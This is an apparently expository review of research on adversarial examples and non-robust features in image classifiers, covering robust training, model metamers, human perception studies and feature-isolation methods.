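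The argument is clearest for a network trained with a penalty of λ times the squared length of the gradient. Suppose the gradient has a part of length 1 along the surface that real images lie on and a perpendicular part of length 3. The penalty is then 10λ, and removing the perpendicular part reduces it to λ. This doesn't change the network's outputs on real images, because real images never vary in that direction. Shrinking the part along the surface would raise the ordinary training loss, because it would make real images of different classes harder to tell apart. Training should therefore remove the perpendicular part first.

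Srinivas and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10, using several kinds of robust training at different strengths. They estimated the image surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them. As they strengthened the robust training, sensitivity off the surface fell steadily, while sensitivity along the surface at first stayed about the same. With even stronger training, sensitivity along the surface also fell, and accuracy dropped sharply.

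They measured how meaningful the gradients were by comparing them with the output of a diffusion model, an image generator that can estimate how to change an image to make it more typical. The similarity was highest at intermediate levels of robustness and fell when robust training was too strong. It also rose and then fell on a smaller version of ImageNet. The mechanism predicts this pattern, but shared invariance alone does not explain why the gradients would become less meaningful as robustness increases.

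Other studies cited by Srinivas and colleagues suggest a close link between robustness and readable gradients. Kaur and colleagues found readable gradients in networks made robust by randomised smoothing, which averages a network's answers over noisy copies of an image. Adversarial training therefore isn't essential for producing them. Ganz and colleagues found that training a network to have readable gradients can make it more robust.

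But Srinivas and colleagues haven't proved that robust training reduces off-surface sensitivity in deep networks. They scored similarity with a measure based on AlexNet's activations, which is known to match human judgements well, but they didn't have people judge these gradients. The mechanism also doesn't show whether the off-surface directions are useless. An autoencoder tends to discard directions in which images vary little, which are also the directions in which a useful linear feature is most fragile. Some of the sensitivity that Srinivas and colleagues count as off the surface may therefore come from useful non-robust features.

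Moving along the surface doesn't have to change the object, since backgrounds vary too. Srinivas and colleagues prove that the gradients of an ideal classifier are confined to the parts of an image that carry information about its class. To test this, they added a distracting letter "A" to MNIST images. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network.

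### Images that match for a network but not for people

Networks can respond to changes that people don't notice, which makes them vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. They can also fail to respond to changes that are obvious to people. Adversarial training directly targets only the first problem.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested the second in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A model metamer is an artificial image that produces nearly the same activations in some layer of a network as a natural image does. To make one, they started from random noise and adjusted it by gradient descent until the activations matched. The network then classified the two images alike. The method is close to the inversion test of Engstrom and colleagues, but here people had to identify the metamers by choosing among 16 categories.

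People recognised metamers from the last layers of ten standard networks barely better than chance. Adversarial training made metamers significantly more recognisable in every version tested, and training with random perturbations of the same size did not. But people still recognised late-layer metamers from adversarially trained networks less well than natural images. The recognisable pictures of Engstrom and colleagues therefore show a real improvement over standard networks, but not a full match with human vision.

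More robust networks weren't reliably closer to human vision either. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and how well people recognised the metamers was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. One filtered out fine detail before each reduction in resolution, and the other began with a stage modelled on the primate visual cortex. People recognised the first network's metamers much more often.

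Less reliance on texture doesn't explain why robust networks' metamers are easier to recognise. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) reports that robust networks use larger structures and rely less on fine texture than standard ones. But training on images with altered textures also makes networks rely more on shape, and Feather and colleagues found that the metamers of networks trained this way were as hard to recognise as those of standard networks.

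Other networks, like people, usually failed to recognise a standard network's late-layer metamers, but these networks did better with metamers from adversarially trained networks. Feather and colleagues conclude that each standard network fails to respond to some changes because of its own quirks, and that adversarial training removes some of these.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied a larger set of images, all those that a network assigns to a class with a probability above 0.9. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and changing the pixels until the network was confident enough. They then calculated the effective number of dimensions in which the samples varied:

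d = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

where λⱼ is the variance along the j-th principal direction. If the samples vary equally along ten directions and not at all along the others, d is 10. For photographs of one CIFAR-10 class, d was about 10. For the images that a standard network confidently assigned to that class, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072.

Among 18 networks, those with a lower d tended to have higher robust accuracy. Even for the most robust networks, d was usually far higher than for photographs, and the samples matched human perception only in the few classes with the lowest d.

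Salvatore and colleagues argue that high dimension causes vulnerability, because a set that fills most of image space lies close to every image. But a high d could also be a consequence of a network's vulnerability. Random noise varies in all 3,072 dimensions, so if a tiny change makes a network confidently label noise as a cat, the resulting samples vary almost exactly as the noise did. The comparison with photographs also leaves out drawings, recoloured pictures and other unusual images that people would confidently call cats.

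### When the attacked image misleads people too

If perturbations for robust networks add parts of the target class, some of them should change what people see, even within the usual size limit. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found many images altered in this way while studying the limits of adversarial training in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

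They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images, and fitted a formula for the loss under attack. For artificial images as good as real ones, it has the form

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images and the other letters are fitted constants. Larger networks and datasets shrink the first two terms, but E remains. The fit predicts that robust accuracy at 8/255 will level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as their best network needed, so this is a very long extrapolation.

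That network had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, so AutoAttack left 2,629 of the 10,000 test images misclassified. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled these images. The people were right about 64% of the time on average, well below their accuracy on the same images before the attack. If they had labelled all the other attacked images correctly, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46%.

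Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. In about 280 of these (39%), most labellers gave the same wrong answer as the network. The rest were ambiguous and showed no clear object.

About one in nine of the images that fooled the network also misled most of the people in the same way. This is direct evidence that robust networks' perturbations can depict another class, but most of them don't. The study is small, and its labellers knew the project. The 90% figure isn't a firm limit on human performance, because the attack targeted the network, and an attack on a different network would produce different images. The figure's agreement with the predicted limit for networks could be a coincidence.

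### The best robust networks

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Bunzel listed the leaders in July 2026, when the newest entry dated from 2024.

| Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy, same network | Clean accuracy, best standard network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
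| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

An attack at 8/255 lowers the accuracy of the leading CIFAR-10 network by 18.3 percentage points. Bartoldson and colleagues attacked a network with the same basic architecture and similar accuracy, and found that 7.3% of the test set became invalid, meaning that people could no longer label the images. If the share is about the same for the current leader, at least 11 points of its loss come from images that people can still label. In those images, a perturbation of at most 8/255 reverses the evidence the network uses but not the evidence people use. Adversarial training has therefore reduced, but not eliminated, these networks' dependence on fragile features.

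On ImageNet, the leading network loses 16.7 points of accuracy when the perturbation budget is half as large. Bartoldson and colleagues didn't count invalid images for ImageNet, so it is unclear how much of that loss is unavoidable.

The gap in clean accuracy between robust networks and the best standard ones is consistent with the idea that robust networks give up useful but fragile features, though differences in architecture may also contribute. When Bunzel compared each robust network with a standard one of the same or a similar architecture, the average gap shrank from 12.0 to 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget, and from 17.9 to 8.5 points on ImageNet. Only two robust networks did better than their standard counterparts, each by 0.4 points or less.

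## Whether non-robust features are real properties of images

Robust networks seem to lose accuracy on ordinary photographs because they give up useful but fragile features. Researchers disagree about what those features are. Ilyas and colleagues regard them as genuine regularities in photographs, though people don't use them. Others describe them as shortcuts that work for only one method of training, or as small parts of things people recognise. They could also be artefacts of the way a network processes images. These descriptions can overlap. For example, a faint trace of a whisker is both a regularity in photographs and part of a cat.

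### Regularities that people don't use

The relabelled datasets are the main evidence for Ilyas and colleagues' view, but a trained network computed every perturbation in them. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Lopes and colleagues avoided this problem by filtering ordinary photographs.

Any image is a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies. The low frequencies contain gradual changes in brightness and colour, while the high frequencies contain changes from one pixel to the next. Yin and colleagues removed most of the frequencies from ImageNet photographs, then trained and tested networks on what was left. Guessing among the 1,000 classes would give 0.1% accuracy. With only the lowest frequencies, the pictures looked like blobs of colour, but a network classified over 30% of them correctly. With only high frequencies, the pictures looked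 almost blank, but accuracy was about 50%.

No network had edited these images, so knowledge distillation can't explain the result. Photographs do contain faint patterns that predict the class. But the accuracy alone doesn't show how small a perturbation would reverse these patterns, so they may not all be non-robust features. It also doesn't show that they are meaningless to people. Yin and colleagues had to amplify the filtered images to make their content visible, so some patterns may be too faint to see but recognisable once amplified.

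In another test, they added noise of a single frequency to CIFAR-10 images. A standard network was very sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. An adversarially trained network was much less sensitive to high frequencies but slightly more sensitive to the lowest ones. They also cite earlier results in which adversarial training lowered accuracy on images with severely altered contrast from 85.66% to 55.29%. A network that withstands small perturbations can therefore still depend on patterns that other changes destroy.

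The frequency of a change to an image only roughly predicts whether the change will lower a network's accuracy. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on images with added noise that had the same frequencies as fog, its accuracy on the foggiest images fell from 74.3% to 46.3%.

### Shortcuts of a training method

Li and colleagues argue that a truly useful feature should help networks that learn in different ways. They compared supervised learning, which uses labels, with three methods that don't:

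- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image, and different outputs for different images.
- Masked image modelling hides patches of an image and trains a network to fill them in.
- Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images.

Li and colleagues made robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and of Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They used Ilyas and colleagues' method of matching activations, with a robust network for the robust versions and a standard network for the non-robust ones. They trained a network on each version with each training method, then trained a linear classifier on the network's outputs, using the labels from the same version. The score was the classifier's accuracy on ordinary test images divided by the accuracy the same training method achieved after training on ordinary images. A score of 1 means the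 rebuilt images were as useful for training as the originals.

| Training method, Tiny-ImageNet | Robust version | Non-robust version |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Diffusion | 0.861 | 0.141 |
| Contrastive | 0.775 | 0.074 |

On CIFAR-10, contrastive learning scored 0.791 with the robust version, the lowest score of any method. It scored 0.433 with the non-robust version, where the lowest score was 0.307.

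Li and colleagues compare non-robust features to a backdoor, a mark that someone adds to all the training images of one class. A supervised network can learn to recognise the class by the mark, even though the mark contains no information about the object. The comparison is limited because a backdoor helps only on marked photographs, whereas supervised networks trained on non-robust features can classify ordinary ones.

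The low scores show that the other methods didn't learn to use these patterns, but this could happen even if the patterns were genuine regularities. In the non-robust version, the visible content doesn't match the label. A network trained without labels will mostly represent the visible content, so it gives the linear classifier little information about the label.

The other methods also do little to make a network represent faint patterns. Suppose a network is trained to fill in hidden patches, and its loss is the squared error in each pixel value. Missing a faint pattern with a typical size of 0.01 adds 0.0001 to the loss, while missing visible content with a typical size of 0.25 adds 0.0625, or 625 times as much. Contrastive learning discourages a network from using anything that the alterations disturb, which may include many fragile patterns.

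Li and colleagues also extracted non-robust features from networks trained by the three other methods, and found that these didn't transfer well between methods either. Each method seems to produce its own non-robust features.

Perturbations transferred well between three architectures all trained with labels, but poorly between two ResNet-50 networks, one trained with labels and the other by contrastive learning. Differences in architecture therefore don't explain the poor transfer between training methods. If non-robust features are regularities in the data, the training method must affect which ones a network learns.

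Li and colleagues also tested whether training on robust features is enough to make a network robust. They attacked CIFAR-10 networks using AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and measured accuracy. A supervised network scored 0.00% after training on ordinary images and 3.52% after training on images rebuilt from a robust network. A contrastive network trained on the same rebuilt images scored 0.23%. In a separate test at the same budget, a supervised classifier trained on robust images scored 12.37%. The result therefore depends on the setup, but accuracy was low in every case.

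They conclude that the data alone may not be the source of vulnerability. Another possible reason is that the rebuilt images still contain fragile patterns, as Crawford and colleagues found when they replicated the robustified dataset.

### Small parts of meaningful features

A pattern in a perturbation may look like noise even though it belongs to something people recognise. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon give a dog's nose and a cat's whiskers as examples of small parts that predict the class but are easy to alter.

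Suppose a dog differs from the background by 0.1 in each of 1,000 pixel values, ten of which belong to its nose. The whole pattern has an ℓ2 length of 3.16, and the nose has a length of 0.32. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can erase the nose but can weaken the whole pattern by only about 16%. A detector for the nose is therefore much more fragile than a detector for the whole dog. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can change every pixel value at once, so low contrast makes a pattern fragile, rather than small size.

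To test whether non-robust features are related to robust ones, Springer and colleagues trained classifiers on relabelled perturbed images, using both random and fixed targets. They tested these classifiers on images rebuilt to match the activations of a robust network. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the rebuilt images shouldn't contain non-robust features, and the classifiers should do no better than guessing, or worse than guessing if trained with fixed targets.

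The table gives some of the results. ImageNet-9 is a set of small photographs of nine kinds of animal. The last two columns differ in the ℓ2 budget used to train the robust network.

| Dataset and targets | Ordinary test images | Rebuilt, ε = 1/4 | Rebuilt, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random | 46.8% | 22.1% | 21.4% |
| CIFAR-10, fixed | 21.9% | 12.8% | 13.2% |
| ImageNet-9, random | 49.2% | 24.6% | 31.4% |
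| ImageNet-9, fixed | 38.3% | 21.8% | 23.7% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on ImageNet-9. Leakage could have raised the random-target scores. The fixed-target scores are about twice the chance level on ImageNet-9 but only slightly above it on CIFAR-10.

Springer and colleagues conclude that at least some non-robust features respond to the same patterns as robust ones. This conclusion depends on the assumption that the only fragile patterns in the rebuilt images belong to robust features. If rebuilding also adds unrelated fragile patterns, the classifiers could be using those instead. The test shows that both kinds of feature are present in the same images, but not that one is part of the other.

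Another of their results supports the idea that networks share more of their robust features than of their non-robust ones. A standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 58.3% of CIFAR-10 images rebuilt from a standard network, but 79.9% of those rebuilt from a slightly robust one (ε = 1/16). This may be because many small parts of a dog predict its class, so two networks can learn different parts while both recognizing the dog as a whole.

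### Artefacts

In science, an artefact is a regular pattern that comes from both the object and the instrument or method used to study it. For example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, although the horn doesn't change. A listener who doesn't know this may draw the wrong conclusion about the horn, but someone who understands the effect can use it to calculate the train's speed.

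Another example is the overshoot that appears when a sum of smooth waves approximates a signal with a sudden jump. Near the jump, the sum overshoots by about 9% of the jump's height, and adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but doesn't remove it. In a heartbeat recording, the overshoot would help someone find when the jump happened but mislead someone measuring its voltage.

Non-robust features could carry real information about the class from the photographs, in a form determined by the network's processing. Goh's contaminated feature is a clear candidate, because removing its useless part makes it more robust and slightly more useful. Interference from superposition is another, since it depends on how a network arranges its features. By contrast, a feature that pools many weak but predictive directions would lose information if those directions were removed.

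One way to look for artefacts is to study the same images with several methods and see which patterns appear in all of them. Li and colleagues' comparison of training methods works like this, and many non-robust features don't appear with every method. But a pattern that only one method detects can still be real. For example, many birds have four kinds of colour receptor and can see differences in plumage that most people, who have three, can't.

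Whether to use a pattern that may be an artefact depends on the purpose. A fragile pattern in X-rays may help predict a diagnosis when all the images come from the same scanner. A researcher who wants to know how the disease changes tissue must first find out whether the pattern comes from the tissue, the scanner or the network. Even for prediction, such patterns are risky because blurring or compressing the images can destroy them, as it did in Mouton and colleagues' medical datasets.

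### Attempts to isolate the features

These accounts would be easier to test if researchers could list a network's features and measure each one. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, did this for a simplified kind of network that is extremely wide and trains in very small steps. The weights of such a network hardly change during training, and a formula gives its outputs after training.

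The formula uses the neural tangent kernel, Θ(x, x′), which measures how similar two images are to the network. It is the inner product of two gradients, which give the effect of each weight on the network's output for x and for x′. The kernel for every pair of training images forms a matrix with eigenvectors vᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ. After training, the network's output for an image x is

f(x) = Σ (1/λᵢ)·(Θ(x, X)·vᵢ)·(vᵢ·Y), summed over all i

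where Θ(x, X) lists the similarities between x and the training images, and Y lists the training labels. Tsilivis and Kempe treat each term in the sum as a feature. They measure its usefulness by its accuracy when it classifies images alone, and its robustness by its accuracy under a one-step gradient attack.

They applied this to MNIST digits and to the cars and planes in CIFAR-10. The features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust, and some were easy to interpret. One seemed to represent the main colour of the image, and another horizontal edges. Many features with smaller eigenvalues were useful but not robust, and looked random to people. The leading features were fairly consistent across seven kernels for different architectures.

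Training also fits the features with large eigenvalues first, because the fraction of term i fitted by time t is 1 − exp(−ηλᵢt), where η is the learning rate. When a term with an eigenvalue of 100 is 95% fitted, a term with an eigenvalue of 1 is only 3% fitted. This explains why the gradients of these networks look meaningful early in training and more like noise later.

The method gives direct examples of useful, non-robust features in a non-linear model. But the eigenvectors depend on both the images and the architecture, so we can't tell from them which one is responsible for a non-robust feature. Tsilivis and Kempe also found that keeping only the robust features didn't produce a classifier that was both accurate and robust. They suggest that adversarial training is needed because it changes the features themselves. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, they found that adversarial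 training changed the kernel quickly and gave more weight to its largest eigenvalues.

Kim, Lee and Ro (2022), in *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, tried to separate robust from non-robust features in full-sized, adversarially trained networks. They added random noise to each channel of the last convolutional layer and adjusted the amount so that the network could still predict the correct label. They called a channel robust if it tolerated more noise than a threshold based on its natural variation, and non-robust otherwise. They then passed only the robust or only the non-robust channels to the rest of the network.

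The table gives accuracy for a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10.

| Images | All channels | Robust channels only | Non-robust channels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 79.73% | 99.87% | 34.82% |
| PGD attack | 44.71% | 99.38% | 20.64% |

The robust channels appear almost immune to attack, but they also classify unperturbed images far better than the whole network does. On Tiny-ImageNet, using only these channels raised the same network's accuracy on unperturbed images from 33.98% to 83.11%. A likely reason is that the method uses the correct label to choose the channels. If it keeps channels that favour the correct class and removes those that favour other classes, the choice of channels itself reveals the correct class.

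Kim and colleagues also made images to show what each group of channels responds to, and found recognisable content in both. For attacked images, the non-robust channels produced pictures that resembled the wrong class. This fits the idea that non-robust features can be meaningful, but the networks were adversarially trained, so their features were probably more readable than those of standard networks. The accuracy figures are not good evidence that the method separates the two kinds of feature.

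### Mistakes on unperturbed images

A feature that predicts the label only on average will sometimes point to the wrong class. A feature with values of +1 or −1 and a usefulness of 0.7 is wrong for 15% of images even without an attacker. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for photographs in which non-robust features mislead a standard network in this way.

Zhang and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Both networks were right on 33,071 images and both were wrong on 9,787. Only the standard network was right on 5,002, and only the adversarially trained network was right on 2,140. They call this last group jammed because they think fragile patterns interfere with the standard network's recognition of the object.

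Removing high frequencies from the jammed images raised the standard network's accuracy on them from 0% to 31.8%. The same filter reduced its accuracy from 100% to 85.1% on images that both networks had classified correctly. A stronger filter reduced its accuracy from 100% to 23.7% on the images that only the standard network had classified correctly.

These changes partly follow from how the groups were chosen. The standard network was wrong on every jammed image, so changing them could raise its accuracy but not lower it. Some of them were probably close to its decision boundary, where almost any small change might have corrected the answer. Zhang and colleagues don't report a comparison between two standard networks, which would also disagree on some images. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how many of the 2,140 mistakes come from non-robust features and how many from ordinary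 differences between networks.

Cropping gave a similar result. After Zhang and colleagues trimmed 2% of each image from its edges and enlarged the rest, 738 images left the jammed group and 873 joined it. They take this as evidence that non-robustness moves between images instead of disappearing. But borderline images would produce much the same pattern, since a small change corrects some mistakes and causes others.

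They also combined the high frequencies of jammed images with the low frequencies of images that both networks had classified correctly. The combined image received the jammed image's wrong label in only 0.17% of cases, whereas reassembling a jammed image from its own frequencies preserved the mistake in 99.9% of cases. The effect of the high frequencies therefore depended on the rest of the image, including where its edges and shapes were.

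This is some evidence that not every fragile pattern is a separate regularity with a fixed meaning, though a genuine pattern might also fail to change the answer when the new image contains strong evidence for its own class. The groups of jammed images for different architectures usually overlapped by less than 15% of their combined size, so most of the mistakes depended on the network as well as the photograph.

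### Whether people respond to small perturbations

If non-robust features play no part in human vision, perturbations that exploit them should affect people only as noise would. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested this with perturbations made against ten networks at once. They first passed each image through a filter that imitates the eye's lower resolution away from the centre of vision. The perturbations changed each pixel value by up to 32 of 256 brightness levels, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

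Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 participants each image for about 63 to 71 milliseconds and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. As a control, they turned the same perturbations upside down before adding them to the images, so the amount of distortion stayed the same but the perturbation no longer matched the picture.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for what appears to be the same experiment. The perturbations raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the control (a 95% confidence interval). When other participants had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, the error rates were 13.5% with the perturbations and 8.9% with the control. The perturbations may have caused some of the effect by hiding important details.

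The later experiments used smaller perturbations and no time limit. In one, participants saw two copies of a photograph, such as one of an omelette, each perturbed towards a different class. They had to choose the copy that looked more like one of those classes, such as a cat. Neither copy looked much like a cat, so the visible object couldn't determine the answer. In other blocks, participants judged the same kind of pair against the other class, so a general preference for one copy couldn't explain the results.

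Across perturbations of 2 to 16 brightness levels, people chose the copy that the networks favoured about 55% to 57% of the time. At two levels, people did so 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network not used to make the perturbations. The human effect at two levels was small (about 0.18 standard deviations) but statistically reliable.

The results show that some of the information in these perturbations affects people, though far less than it affects networks. Veerabadran and colleagues attacked groups of networks, which favours patterns that many networks share, so the results may not apply to perturbations that fool only one network. They also found that people preferred perturbations made with transformer-like networks to those made with convolutional ones, and that the preferred perturbations contained more changes along edges. This fits the idea that some non-robust features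 are faint parts of recognisable shapes.

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) studied more visible patterns. In the first experiment, people saw abstract images that a network had classified as familiar objects, and guessed which of two labels the network had given each one. When the other label was chosen at random, they were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and favoured the correct label for 94% of the images. When the other label was the network's second choice, they favoured the correct label for 71% of the images.

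Other experiments used images that resembled television static, altered digits, small patches of noise and three-dimensional objects with unusual textures. People did better than chance in all of them. But Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could identify the target of a faint perturbation spread over a whole photograph, so their experiments provide little evidence about the usual kind of attack.

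*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) reports much weaker agreement between people and networks. Agreement varied widely between participants and images, and seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as colour. It fell almost to chance when the experiments controlled for the choice of images and possible answers. So people's ability to guess a network's label from a short list doesn't show that they and the network use the same features to recognise objects.

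### Explaining a classifier's decisions

People often explain a classifier's answer with a map of the pixels that affected it most. If non-robust features are real patterns in images, a map that looks like noise may be accurate. Smoothing the map until it shows something recognizable, such as a dog's ears, would make it easier to understand but could hide some of the evidence the network used.

Explaining a robust network instead avoids this difficulty, but it explains a different classifier. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of a standard and a robust ResNet-50, exactly one of the two networks was right on each of 7,142 images, 14% of the total. An explanation of the robust network can't account for the standard network's answers on those images.

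If a feature is a shortcut of one training method, an explanation of it also has to include that method. Comparing networks trained on the same photographs by different methods could show whether they share the feature. If it appears in only one network, it may reveal more about how that network was trained than about the object.

If a noisy-looking feature is part of a recognisable one, a statement such as "the network used the dog's nose" can be broadly correct. A full explanation must also account for why a tiny change to the nose affects the network's output more than the rest of the dog does. Changing the nose and the rest of the dog separately would test whether the nose has this larger effect.

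Explaining an artefact requires finding out where the pattern came from, and knowing which pixels mattered isn't enough to show that. For a diagnosis based on a scan, an investigator would need to vary the scanner, the image processing and the network to find out which produces the pattern. If a pattern's effect depends on the rest of the image, as in the experiment that combined frequencies from different photographs, a list of separate features and their weights would only partly explain the classifier's answer.
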